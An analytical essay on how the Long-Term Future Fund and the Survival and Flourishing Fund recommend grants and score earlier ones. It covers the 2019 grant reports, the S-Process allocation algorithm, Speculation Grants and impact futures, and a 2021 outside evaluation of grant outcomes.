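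Habryka came closest to making a testable prediction when he explained the grant to Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. Metaculus had about 10,000 registered users and had asked for $150,000. He offered $70,000 because nobody worked on the site full-time and he expected it to struggle until somebody did. One of his main aims was to let Metaculus hire someone full-time, and he could imagine strongly recommending the full amount if it found someone good. A later reviewer could check whether Metaculus hired anyone and whether more people used the site afterwards.

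Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment, received $39,000. Habryka knew of nobody else working on the long-term future who had invested seriously in video. He wrote that a typical video on Miles's own channel got about 20,000 views, and that those on Computerphile, a popular computing channel, often got more than 100,000. Habryka's only real reservation was about Miles's earlier plan to make videos for RAISE, a project whose product Habryka doubted. Views are easy to track, but Habryka said he liked Miles partly because Miles wasn't simply trying to maximize them. The hope was that some viewers would become researchers, but Habryka gave no number for that and no way to measure it.

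### The argument under the post

The Forum post drew more than 180 comments. Many praised the report's openness, and one reader found it more informative than a typical GiveWell report. Others attacked individual grants, some so rudely that several commenters warned that nobody would want to write such reports in future.

The most disputed recommendation was $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, to about 650 medallists at two mathematics olympiads. Habryka argued that the book teaches scientific thinking unusually well and that many of the best people in the community had found the community through it. He admitted that he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement of the team, which he called the weakest link in his argument.

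One commenter objected that the grant failed the standard of evidence that effective altruism claims for itself. He argued that the novel, at up to $43 a set, cost more than introductory books about effective altruism, and that olympiad medallists hardly needed lessons in reasoning. He also wrote that a newcomer who read about the grant would be put off the movement. Habryka replied that the grant was not meant to recruit teenagers and that trying to persuade them to join would be wrong. He said the organizers had read the novel and wanted to hand it out, whereas the proposed alternatives would look like advocacy. He also argued that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will do the most good, even when the evidence is hard to communicate, and then explain as much of their thinking as they can.

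A donor who accepts Habryka's reply has to judge the fund's managers by their results, because the managers may have good reasons that they can't fully share. This makes later follow-up on the grants more important.

Other objections concerned how much the committee relied on people it knew. Habryka had said that he rejected some applications because he didn't have time to assess the applicant. One reader would have strongly preferred a fund where knowing a grantmaker, or living near one, wasn't a key part of getting a grant. Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about six of the applicants he wrote up, and that referrals and public writing also counted. He said that vetting a complete stranger would take at least five extra hours, often ten, and that he expected the average grant made without this vetting to do harm. He estimated that the vetting would add 250 to 500 hours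 to the roughly 80 the committee already spent on the round, and all five managers had other jobs. A commenter thought that two people working full-time for a month would be reasonable for granting nearly $1 million.

Readers also questioned the amounts. One asked why Ought needed $50,000 when $15,000 would have sent the same signal. Habryka had been among those least involved in that grant and referred the question to Wage. When asked why CFAR's money came without conditions despite his worries, Habryka said that conditions tempt an organization to do the minimum and hide its problems. He expected to talk to most of CFAR's staff over the following weeks and then either recommend changes tied to further funding, stop funding it, or accept its plans.

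The most favourable assessment came from a commenter who tried to measure what the fund had added. He judged that neither individual donors nor large funders would have found 20 of the 23 grants without it, all except those to Ought, MIRI and CFAR. The 20 grants made up 73 percent of the money. He also wrote that the report's detail would make it possible to assess the fund's track record later.

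His method was too generous because he assumed that nobody else would find small projects. Private donors ended up paying for two of his 20, the olympiad books and a grant to a former CFAR instructor. Habryka had also recommended a third, $27,000 for a forecasting platform, without investigating it in detail, because two other institutions had already done so and had run into only logistical trouble.

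The commenter was right that the report made a later assessment possible, but the managers had no plan to carry one out. When a reader asked about follow-up and what success would look like for each grant, Habryka said that continuous contact with grantees would take more time than any manager had. He expected to review past grants when grantees reapplied, which he thought many would, and he liked that these reviews would have real consequences.

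Waiting for people to reapply gives a skewed picture of how grants turned out, though. A researcher who spent the money and then left the field would probably never apply again, and neither would one who found a well-paid post at an AI company, but the first grant would have failed and the second might have been a great success.

### August 2019 and after

In April 2019, AI Safety Camp received $25,000, and Habryka wrote that he would want to engage with its organizers a fair bit more before renewing the grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's next report, *August 2019* (2019), includes a $41,000 renewal. Habryka had expected at least six months between applications and had not found time to talk with the organizers. He was more uncertain about this grant than about any other he recommended that round, since he had seen little evidence of how the last two camps had gone. After approving it, he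 learned that some of the feedback he had heard was about a different summer school, so he had even less evidence than he had thought. He wrote that he would not fund another camp without investigating much more thoroughly.

The fund paid 13 grants in August, worth $415,697. It had also recommended $150,000 for CFAR but did not pay it. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, estimated very roughly that the August round was 25 percent less cost-effective than April's. Nobody had yet seen the results of either round, but a later evaluator could check whether April's grants turned out better.

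He also warned readers not to judge the round by adding up his criticisms. He could choose only from the projects that applied, and he often backed one because it was the only candidate in an area he cared about. He therefore found fault with nearly everything he funded, but he was still very positive about the round as a whole.

Habryka wrote up three of the August grants because he had the most time, though he might not have made them alone. One gave $36,635 to Chris Chambers, a professor at Cardiff, to promote registered reports, in which a journal agrees to publish a study before the researchers collect any data. This keeps journals from publishing only positive results. Habryka supported the grant but thought it would be quite harmful to require the format for every clinical trial, as Chambers wanted. He argued that if a hundred unlikely treatments each go to trial and one works, a leading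 journal that must decide in advance will probably reject all hundred, and few doctors will hear about the treatment that works. He predicted that registered reports would never exceed 10 to 30 percent of the top journal papers in any field. The writeup largely omits the other managers' reasons for liking the grant.

In both reports, managers recommended grants to people they knew personally. In April, Zhu recommended $30,000 for a man he had founded a company with, and Habryka recommended $20,000 for someone who lived in his group house. In August, three of Zhu's four write-ups concerned friends or housemates. For one who was living with him at the time, Zhu included a separate opinion from Habryka. Larks had complained in 2016 about similar ties at Open Philanthropy. The managers disclosed their ties, which helps readers discount the praise, but readers can't tell whether a stranger with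 the same plan would have received a grant.

For the November 2019 round, the managers published only short write-ups. The earlier, longer ones had depended heavily on Habryka, who was unpaid. By the end of the April discussion, he was already too busy to say whether that level of detail could continue.

The fund continued to report on its grants in 2020, but the Forum post about the April round is dated 18 September, about five months later. By then some grantees could have been well into their projects. A manager who describes the original expectations that late, even honestly, may be influenced by what has happened since.

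### Judging the grants against these texts

The 2019 reports let a later reviewer compare results with what the managers had hoped for, and an outside evaluator did this in 2021 for grants made in 2018 and 2019. The quality of the comparison depends on what each manager wrote down.

| Grant | What the managers or the applicant expected | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent researchers, $30,000 each (April) | Promising ideas about the foundations of AI safety | The opinion of MIRI's researchers, who were to assess the work |
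| Connor Flexman, $20,000 (April) | A significant chance of becoming an excellent generalist researcher | Very little, as Habryka set no date or standard |
| Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, $20,000 (August) | An outline and several chapters of a novel about existential risk within three months | Whether she wrote them |
| HIPE, a network for British civil servants, $60,000 (August) | A full-time staff member in the Cabinet Office | Whether someone did the job for the planned two years |
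| Roam Research, $10,000 (August) | Note-taking software at least as useful as a popular rival, if it succeeded | Whether users of the rival switched |

The easiest results to check are outputs, such as chapters written or a post filled. The managers rarely described an outcome precisely enough for anyone to show later that it had not happened, and they almost never gave a probability or a deadline. Without probabilities, a reviewer who finds that eight of 21 projects disappointed cannot tell whether the managers were overconfident, because they may have expected twelve to disappoint.

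A grant can be hard to score even when its result is clear, because its supporters may judge it by different standards. Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 towards a thesis on mild optimization (getting an AI system to pursue a goal without going to extremes) and corrigibility (whether people can correct the system or shut it down). The summer before, he had designed an impact measure, which is a way of stopping an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought work on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He supported the grant because Turner taught himself the mathematics, attacked problems early and published his thinking for others to criticize. He also relied on other researchers who liked the research itself. If impact measures led nowhere but Turner went on to do excellent work on something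 else, the grant would have succeeded by Habryka's standard and failed by theirs.

The published reasons were also not always the ones that decided a grant. Habryka drafted both sets of 2019 write-ups with Ben Pace, a LessWrong colleague who was not a fund manager, and the two revised them until they matched Habryka's thinking. For the three August grants that other managers preferred, Habryka worked out much of his argument while writing and said it had not affected the decision. The write-ups are therefore a better record of Habryka's beliefs than of the committee's reasons for its votes.

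The reports also leave out most of the rejected applications. Habryka did not want to name applicants without their consent, but he offered to discuss any application publicly if the applicant asked. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the small group that Larks had twice supported, was one of the few applicants that asked. Habryka had read about six of its papers and had given it a positive but not enthusiastic recommendation. He valued its model of how a nuclear war might start more than its broad overviews, and he felt unable to judge its work with policymakers. Seth Baum, the institute's director, replied that someone who knew policy should have assessed that work, and suggested that the fund use outside reviewers.

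Habryka had criticized the press-seeking of the EA Hotel, which offered nearly free lodging in Blackpool to people working on effective altruism projects. After the hotel's founder explained that journalists had turned up uninvited, Habryka marked his criticism as mostly false. He also wrote that he would probably recommend a grant to the hotel in a coming round, but it was not among August's recipients. Most of the other seventy or so unsuccessful applicants stayed anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the managers turned down anything better than what they funded.

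## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants and scores earlier ones

In April 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers tried giving more weight to one person's enthusiasm. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made its first recommendations at the end of that year, built a similar idea into software.

The "S" in S-Process stands for "Simulation". The fund calls the people who evaluate applications *Recommenders* and the donor whose money they direct the *Funder*. The Funder has usually been Jaan Tallinn, who picks the candidates for each panel of Recommenders. In 2021 he chose among the candidates partly at random, looking for a variety of views and a mix of newcomers and experienced people.

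### From stated values to grant amounts

Each Recommender draws a curve, called a marginal utility function, for each applicant they might fund. The curve shows the value of giving that applicant one more dollar at every amount the applicant might already have. The software accepts only curves that stay flat or fall. The Recommenders read one another's notes, meet several times to discuss applicants they disagree about, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends. The Funder draws a curve for each Recommender, showing the value of letting that Recommender direct one more dollar. His curves determine how much money each Recommender controls.

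A computer program then allocates the money. In 2021 it cycled through the Recommenders, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant whose next dollar that Recommender valued most, until the money ran out.

Suppose two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, each control $100,000 and have three applicants. To keep the arithmetic short, the program hands out the money in blocks of $50,000. The table shows how much each Recommender values a dollar in an applicant's first, second and third block.

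| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10, 8, 3 | 8, 5, 1 |
| Training course | 7, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Policy group | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 4, 1 |

Ana goes first and gives $50,000 to the lab, whose first block she values at 10. Ben gives $50,000 to the policy group, whose first block he values at 9. On her next turn, Ana values the lab's second block at 8 and the course's first block at 7, so she gives the lab another $50,000. Ben's best remaining option is the policy group's second block, which he values at 4, so he funds that. The lab and the policy group end up with $100,000 each and the course gets nothing, although both Recommenders see some value in the course and Ana thinks the policy group is worthless.

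A different Funder could change this by trusting Ana with $150,000 and Ben with $50,000. Ana would then have a third turn and spend it on the course, and the policy group would get only $50,000. Averaging the two sets of values and spending the whole $200,000 according to the average would produce the same split.

Ana could also get everything she wanted by understating how much she liked the lab, her favourite. If she claimed that its first block was worth only 5 to her, her first turn would go to the course and her second to the lab. Ben would then value the lab's second block at 5 and the policy group's at 4, so he would pay for the lab's himself. The S-Process relies on Recommenders not misreporting their values in this way.

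Recommenders can also assign a value to "hold", an option that returns money to the Funder for later rounds. If Ben valued holding at 5, it would rank above the policy group's second block.

In 2024 and 2025 the fund added a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which allocates money using the average of everyone's curves. It accounted for about a tenth of the 2025 total. The rest still followed individual participants' enthusiasm, and the fund warns that its recommendations do not especially represent the group's average opinion. The Funder isn't bound by the result and may make grants the process did not endorse.

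### A Recommender's experience in 2021

The six Recommenders in the second round of 2021, which distributed $9.6 million, included Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer then best known for his posts on Covid-19, and Oliver Habryka, who had written most of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 reports. The panel met four times for several hours each time, and Mowshowitz also spent many hours reading applications and talking to applicants. He thought everyone had tried to be honest instead of strategic, and he praised the other members' efforts, but he disagreed with much of how they and the wider effective altruism movement thought.

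His main complaint was that Recommenders had too little time to investigate applicants. Usually one person spent a few hours at most on an applicant, and many applicants got no investigation. Recommenders relied on what they already believed or had heard from people they trusted. He wrote that several applicants received six- or seven-figure grants based on remarkably little. He wanted the fund to hire people to do preliminary research, since the Recommenders had other jobs and could not easily double their hours.

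He also thought there was too much money for the applicants available, and that any one of the six, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each of them liked projects that the others would have passed over. An applicant therefore only had to seem a better use of the money than keeping it, even if other applicants were stronger.

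The shape of the curves gave applicants a reason to ask for more than they needed. In 2021 a Recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between. The default was a straight line. Suppose the program stops funding an applicant when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. Under the default, an applicant who could use $400,000 would get $200,000, and an equally good one who could use only $200,000 would get $100,000. To give the second applicant the full $200,000, a Recommender would have to pretend it could use $400,000 or bend the curve artificially. Mowshowitz regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, a group of mathematicians he admired, and blamed the default curves and the institute's reasonable request. Recommenders can now draw any curve that doesn't rise, so they no longer need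 these workarounds, but a large request can still sway them.

He also questioned whether the numbers measured impact. He argued that if Recommenders had really estimated impact, some applicants would have scored a hundred or a thousand times higher than others, but nobody entered values that far apart. Recommenders had mostly ranked the applicants and then chosen numbers that looked sensible. That does little harm when the program uses the values only to determine which applicant a Recommender prefers, but the fund later used them to score earlier grants too.

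The procedure also gives Recommenders no way to record that a grant would do harm. A Recommender enters zero whether they think a project is mediocre or dangerous, and the project is still funded if another Recommender likes it enough. Philosophers call the general problem the *unilateralist's curse*, in which several people can each act alone and the one who most overestimates the benefits does so. Mowshowitz suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values that the others could see.

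He gave the example of AI Objectives, then a project at the Foresight Institute, which received money in that round over his strong objection. He thought its political aims for AI would do more harm than its research would do good. Three years later, when he was again a Recommender, the AI Objectives Institute received $538,000, all from the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender and none from his own track.

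The discussion of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which plans how to keep people fed after a nuclear war, shows the kinds of reasons behind an amount that the fund's table leaves out. Some Recommenders doubted that ALLFED could grow or that its technical ideas would work. Others wanted to reward it for founding the field. Someone had also told ALLFED that it overstated the yearly risk of nuclear war because it had not adjusted for the decades without one, and ALLFED had not changed the figure. Mowshowitz made his own estimate, found that the case for funding still held, and applied only a moderate penalty. ALLFED first replied that its source had already made the adjustment, but after several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz it revised its model to his satisfaction.

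### Thirteen rounds and what the fund publishes about them

Before most rounds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates how much it will give away. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists the estimates up to 2024 beside the totals.

| Round | Estimate ($ million) | Total announced ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1–2 | 2.01 |
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 |
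| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 |
| 2024, controls built into AI chips | 1–4 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 |
| 2026, main round | 14–28 | 63.64 |

Ten of the thirteen totals exceed the top of the estimated range. The 2026 total is more than twice the top, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned that round with Tallinn as its only Funder, before Dustin Moskovitz joined. Three smaller 2026 rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, have their own panels, and the fund expects to announce their results by the end of November.

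The fund's tables give no reasons, and it does not publish the curves or the Recommenders' notes. Recommenders may remain anonymous, as three of the twelve did in 2025. They may publish their own curves if they protect the applicants' privacy and the other Recommenders' anonymity.

An asterisk means that a Recommender wanted to publicly disown a recommendation. In 2025, Zig Zag Technology's $30,000 recommendation had one asterisk, and the $667,000 recommendation for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio had two. In 2021, a single Recommender could keep a grant off the public list, although the money would still be paid. That year's panel unanimously gave up this power, because anyone who had it and didn't use it would seem to endorse every grant on the list.

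The fund also publishes what its Recommenders would have done with more money, which is rare among funders. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff reran the 2025 curves with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. METR, originally recommended $548,000, would have received another $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second. MIRI, originally recommended $1.6 million, would have received only another $30,000 or $160,000. These increases are more informative than the original amounts for a donor choosing between the two organizations, because they show how the Recommenders would have allocated additional money.

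### The 2025 round and the MIRI row

The 2025 panel had six Recommenders on a Main Track and three on each of two specialized tracks. The Freedom Track was concerned with AI and concentrations of power, and the Fairness Track with AI that helps people who have little power. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in total. For each specialized track, the table's last column covers applications where the applicant had asked for that track's attention, regardless of which Recommenders funded them.

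| Track | Estimate ($ million) | Recommended by its panel ($ million) | Recommended to applications aimed at it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6–12 | 14.97 | 18.91 (aimed at neither specialized track) |
| Freedom | 2–4 | 13.99 | 1.11, plus 10.71 aimed at both |
| Fairness | 2–4 | 1.80 | 3.60, plus 10.71 aimed at both |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | 3.58 | not applicable |

The three Freedom Recommenders directed nearly as much money as the six on the Main Track. At least $2.2 million of what the Freedom Recommenders directed went to applicants who had not asked to be considered for the Freedom Track. The fund acknowledges that its Recommenders supported applicants outside their own tracks so much that the distinctions between tracks became less meaningful.

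The tracks' names are also a poor guide to which causes were funded. In the outside tally of the year's recipients, AI received about $29.4 million, biosecurity $2.6 million, other catastrophic risks $0.2 million and everything else $2.1 million. Some recipients do several kinds of work, so the AI figure is the midpoint between $28.2 million for organizations that clearly work on AI and $30.6 million for all organizations that do some AI work.

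The Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI and the Freedom Track recommended $1,561,000, about 34 times as much. The gap may not reflect a sharp disagreement, because two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI.

Recommenders disclose possible conflicts of interest with applicants, and the rest of the panel votes on whether to bar them from funding those applicants. A recommender with a conflict may answer questions but otherwise stays out of the discussion. The panel probably barred Bourgon and Soares from funding their employer, MIRI, but the fund doesn't publish who was barred. If they were barred, the $46,000 came from the other four recommenders, and the two people on the track most likely to value MIRI's work had no say.

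Mowshowitz's experience in 2021 supports this reading. The panel barred him from funding Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, because he wrote for the site and knew its staff. He believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money. In 2025 he sat on the Freedom Track, which recommended $26,000 for Lightcone, while the Main Track recommended $1,245,000. If he was barred again, the explanation for MIRI's row also applies to Lightcone's, with the tracks reversed.

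Conflicts don't explain everything, however. In 2024 neither Bourgon nor Soares was among the named Recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists nothing for MIRI from the Main Track and $54,000 from the Freedom Track. Both named Freedom Recommenders, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, served in both years, so at least two of the three panel members were the same when the amount rose to $1,561,000. MIRI may have asked for more or made a better case, the unnamed member may have changed, or the larger budget may have covered organizations lower on a Recommender's list. Outsiders can't tell which of these explains the increase without seeing the curves or the reasons.

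The amount also overstates what MIRI was sure to get. Of the $1,607,000 total, $215,000 was a fast grant awarded before the round. The remaining $1,392,000 was a matching pledge, which depended on MIRI raising the same sum by the end of 2025. Applicants who accepted pledges got higher evaluations, because the software counted the outside money they would have to raise. They chose their own matching rates, so two pledges of the same size can require raising very different amounts. The Centre for the Governance of AI was pledged $696,000 at 25 cents per outside dollar and would need to raise $2.78 million to collect it all.

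### Speculation Grants

A round takes six to eight months, which is too slow for some applicants. In 2022 the fund gave about 20 people, whom it calls *Speculators*, budgets totalling roughly $4 million to recommend *Speculation Grants* before a round, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and Speculator, described his $200,000 as money to give to charities in any way he saw fit, ideally for something to do with the survival and flourishing of civilization. The early list is varied, with $340,000 for a Language Model Safety Fund, $30,000 for a mathematics circle in Oregon and $20,000 for a society of cave explorers. It gives no reasons for these grants.

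*SFF's Speculation Grants Program* reports that by February 2025 there were about 40 Speculators with about $20 million. A single Speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request.

Speculators now also affect who enters the S-Process, since an application that none of them supports will probably never reach a panel. Only a Speculation Grant guarantees that a panel will consider an application, and over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. A Recommender can add an application without one, but rarely does. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund required Recommenders only to skim each guaranteed application.

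A Speculation Grant counts as an advance on the total the panel later recommends. An applicant with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a $200,000 recommendation gets another $150,000. If the panel recommends only $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

### How an impact future settles

The fund records an *impact future* for each Speculation Grant. When the next round ends, the impact future "settles", meaning the fund adds to the Speculator's budget according to how highly the panel valued the grant. No money goes to the Speculator personally. The budget is a spreadsheet entry recording how much advice the fund plans to take from that person.

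The software first calculates how much the panel valued the grant's dollars. It sets the value of the best dollar in the round at $1 and measures every other dollar against it, so a $50,000 grant can be worth at most $50,000 in these "first dollars". If the Speculator is also a Recommender, the software removes that person's curves before scoring their grant. The result for grant *i* is its value, *vᵢ*.

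Tallinn then chooses a total sum, *S*, for settling all the grants in the round. The software divides it in proportion to their values:

- multiplier *m* = *S* ÷ (sum of all *vᵢ*)
- amount added to the Speculator's budget = *m* × *vᵢ*

In the fund's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for Beta Institute, which leaves her $150,000. The next panel values that grant at $33,000 in first dollars. Tallinn sets *S* at three times the total value of all the grants, so *m* is 3. Alice's future settles at 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, which raises her budget from $150,000 to $249,000.

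Alice gains $49,000, but the multiplier accounts for much of that. With *m* at 3, she would come out ahead on any grant that the panel valued at more than a third of its cost. She could never come out ahead if *m* were 1, because a first-dollar value can't exceed the cost.

Suppose that Alice and another Speculator, Bob, each made a $50,000 grant, that the panel valued Alice's at $33,000 and Bob's at $17,000, and that Tallinn set *S* at $100,000, the total they had spent. The multiplier would be 2, so Alice would get back $66,000 and Bob $34,000. She would gain the $16,000 that he lost. When the programme stays the same size, a Speculator's budget grows only if the panel valued their grants above the average for all Speculators. The budgets would change in the same way whether both grants were excellent or both were useless. The programme as a whole grows only if Tallinn chooses to put more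 money in.

Scores from different years aren't comparable either, because the best dollar in every round counts as $1, whether the round is strong or weak. The scores also treat the Recommenders' values as amounts, but Mowshowitz thought that in 2021 those values were reliable only as rankings. If that is still true, the difference between $33,000 and $17,000 shows little more than that the panel preferred one grant to the other.

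### Comparing Speculation Grants with later recommendations

The fund does not publish how individual impact futures settle, so outsiders can't see which Speculators did well. It does publish a rougher comparison between what Speculators had already given each recommended applicant and what the panel then recommended. In 2025, Speculation Grants exceeded the panel's recommendations for seven applicants, by a total of $0.59 million.

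| Applicant | Speculation Grant | Panel's recommendation | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $235,000 | $85,000 | $150,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $433,911 | $289,000 | $144,911 |
| Secure AI Project | $520,000 | $383,000 | $137,000 |
| The Vitalism Charity Project | $340,000 | $220,000 | $120,000 |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
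| ALLFED | $40,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| James Payor | $210,000 | $202,000 | $8,000 |

Speculation Grants exceeded the panel's recommendation for seven of the roughly 80 recommended applicants that had them, but this is weak evidence that the Speculators and the panel agreed closely. Most of the other grants were small, often $20,000 to $40,000, and a panel that likes an applicant at all will usually recommend more than that. So the seven are mainly applicants with large Speculation Grants. The Secure AI Project has one of the largest, yet the panel recommended more for it than for most applicants on the list.

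The comparison also leaves out the clearest disagreements. If a Speculator gave $100,000 to an applicant and the panel then recommended nothing, that applicant would not be in the table. The published $0.59 million can't include any such case, because the seven excesses add up to all of it.

In 2024 the excess was $0.85 million, and more than half of it came from one grant. A Speculator had granted $480,000 to a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and ethics, but the panel recommended $32,000. As a share of all Speculation Grants to recommended applicants, the excess fell from about 18 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in 2025. Speculators may have become better at predicting the panel's recommendations, but the panel also recommended far more money in 2025, which would shrink the excess even if their predictions had not improved.

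In both years, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute's Speculation Grants exceeded its recommendation. In 2024 it received a $260,000 Speculation Grant and a $53,000 recommendation, and Speculators still gave it $235,000 before the next round. The fund allows Speculators to spend some or all of their budgets on things the S-Process is unlikely to value, though it will probably give them smaller budgets afterward. A Speculator who believes the panel is wrong about the institute would make such a grant, and the system has no way to establish who was right.

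### Why a later opinion is not an outcome

The panel scores grants soon after they are made. For the 2026 main round, Speculators could approve grants until 6 May, and the fund expected to announce the panel's recommendations in September. If a Speculator had backed the physicist with the $60,000 test of language models in early May, the panel would have scored the grant about four months into her year, when she might have some code and no paper. A grant made just after the deadline would be scored about a year later, which is long enough to produce an output such as a paper but seldom long enough to see its effects. The score is therefore mostly a second judgment made before the results are known, by different people with more discussion.

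Having a panel judge the grants a second time has some value. A Speculator who recommended grants to friends, as some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did in 2019, would run out of money unless the panel, which votes without that Speculator's curves, agreed that the friends deserved the grants. Waiting for outcomes would also leave Speculators with spent budgets for years before they learned anything about their grants.

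But the panel is not very independent of the Speculators. Five of the nine Recommenders named in 2025 (Soares, Mowshowitz, Watson, Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár) were also on the fund's public list of Speculators that February. They scored their fellow Speculators' grants, although the software removed each person's curves when it scored that person's own grants. Recommenders also know that nearly every application has already impressed at least one Speculator, and Mowshowitz had seen in 2021 how far first impressions could spread when nobody had time to investigate. If both groups wrongly believe that a line of research matters, the Speculators who backed it will still get larger budgets.

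The fund looks at grantees again when they reapply, and past results may well influence the new panel. Between 2024 and 2025, the total recommended for the Center for AI Safety fell from $1,146,000 to $289,000, while the total for the AI Futures Project rose from $505,000 to $2,035,000. These changes could reflect what each organization achieved with the earlier money. They could equally reflect its other income or a change of Recommenders, since none of those named for the 2025 Main Track had served on it in 2024.

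## The 2021 outside evaluation of Long-Term Future Fund grants

In June 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* gave the first published systematic check of what became of the grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Ozzie Gooen suggested the evaluation while he and Sempere were exploring whether the effective altruism movement could evaluate more of its own projects. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor one of its large donors had already done it.

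Nuño Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, hoping to get 80 percent of the value of a full evaluation for 20 percent of the effort. He consulted very few people, partly to save time and partly because he and Ozzie Gooen wanted to know how much an outsider could find out alone. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. These presumably included the $70,000 grant Gooen received in April 2019.

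### Twenty-three ratings

The shares and averages below follow from Sempere's counts and sums.

| Rating | Grants | Share of grants | Money | Share of money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 | 22% | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 | 18% | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 | 10% | $26,667 |
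| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 | 14% | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 | 36% | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 | 100% | $34,941 |

In Sempere's table, 11 of the 23 grants did as well as expected or better, which is 48 percent of the grants and 41 percent of the money. His text gives "a 30 to 40% success rate" without showing how he got it. Adding the five excluded grants to the total would give figures in that range, since 11 of 28 is 39 percent and $325,750 of $998,650 is 33 percent. But he had not judged those five, so it would be wrong to count them as failures.

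The lowest success rate the table allows is 11 of 23, or 48 percent. If all six grants with very little information succeeded, the rate would be 17 of 23, or 74 percent. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

If successful projects leave traces online more often than failed ones, finding nothing about a grant is some evidence that it failed. Suppose that of 100 grants, 40 succeed and leave traces, 15 succeed without traces, 15 fail and leave traces, and 30 fail without traces. A reviewer should give a grant a 55 percent chance of success before searching and a 33 percent chance (15 out of 45) after finding nothing. On these invented numbers, two of the six grants for which the search found nothing would be successes, and the overall success rate would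 be 57 percent.

Most of the money in the "very little information" row probably comes from one grant, the $150,000 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). That grant is larger than the total for any of the three rows directly above it. It can't be in the top row either, because that row includes $39,000 for the video maker Robert Miles, which leaves only $139,500. If Sempere had excluded CFAR, the other four exclusions would total $45,000, which is less than Gooen's $70,000 grant alone. So the evaluation probably reports nothing about the largest grant of the April round.

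### The two published cases

Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Together those nine drew about 963,000 views, so if the fund gave $39,000 a year, it paid about 8 cents a view. Sempere put the figure at 7 cents and rated the grant more successful than expected.

Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and probably some advertising revenue. Sempere therefore thought about the fund's Shapley value, which is its share of the credit for a joint result, calculated by averaging what it adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. He considered even 30 cents a view pretty cheap. At that price, the fund would get credit for roughly a quarter of the views.

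He acknowledged that the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which is difficult to measure. The comparison with the old average also doesn't show how much the channel would have grown without the grant.

The other published case is a $50,000 grant to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for Kocherga, a Moscow hub for people interested in effective altruism and in reasoning well. The hub's website is in Russian, and Sempere found the project hard to judge from outside, so he asked Matyuhin about it. Matyuhin reported that the grant had kept Kocherga going until it became financially independent in 2020. It had since moved online and was running 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected and thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier.

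When asked, Matyuhin gave an account of what would have happened without the money, which the searches could not provide. But Matyuhin also had the most reason to think the grant had mattered.

### Whose expectations?

A reader asked what "than expected" referred to. Sempere replied that he had judged each grant by whether it had achieved the purpose given in the fund's published reasons, or something similarly valuable.

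For several grants, the Long-Term Future Fund's reasons contain almost nothing to compare a result with. The fund gave Shahar Avin $40,000 for a research assistant and other expenses because it liked his past work and people it trusted recommended him. Lucius Caviola received $50,000 towards a postdoctoral position at Harvard because an academic the managers trusted thought well of him. Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 was partly meant to support her while she looked for the right place to work, so a search for her papers could miss the main result.

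Orpheus Lummis received $10,000, one of the smallest grants, for a period of study. His plan was among the easiest to check, since it included a public index of AI safety papers and his own versions of well-known learning algorithms. Habryka felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended in that round.

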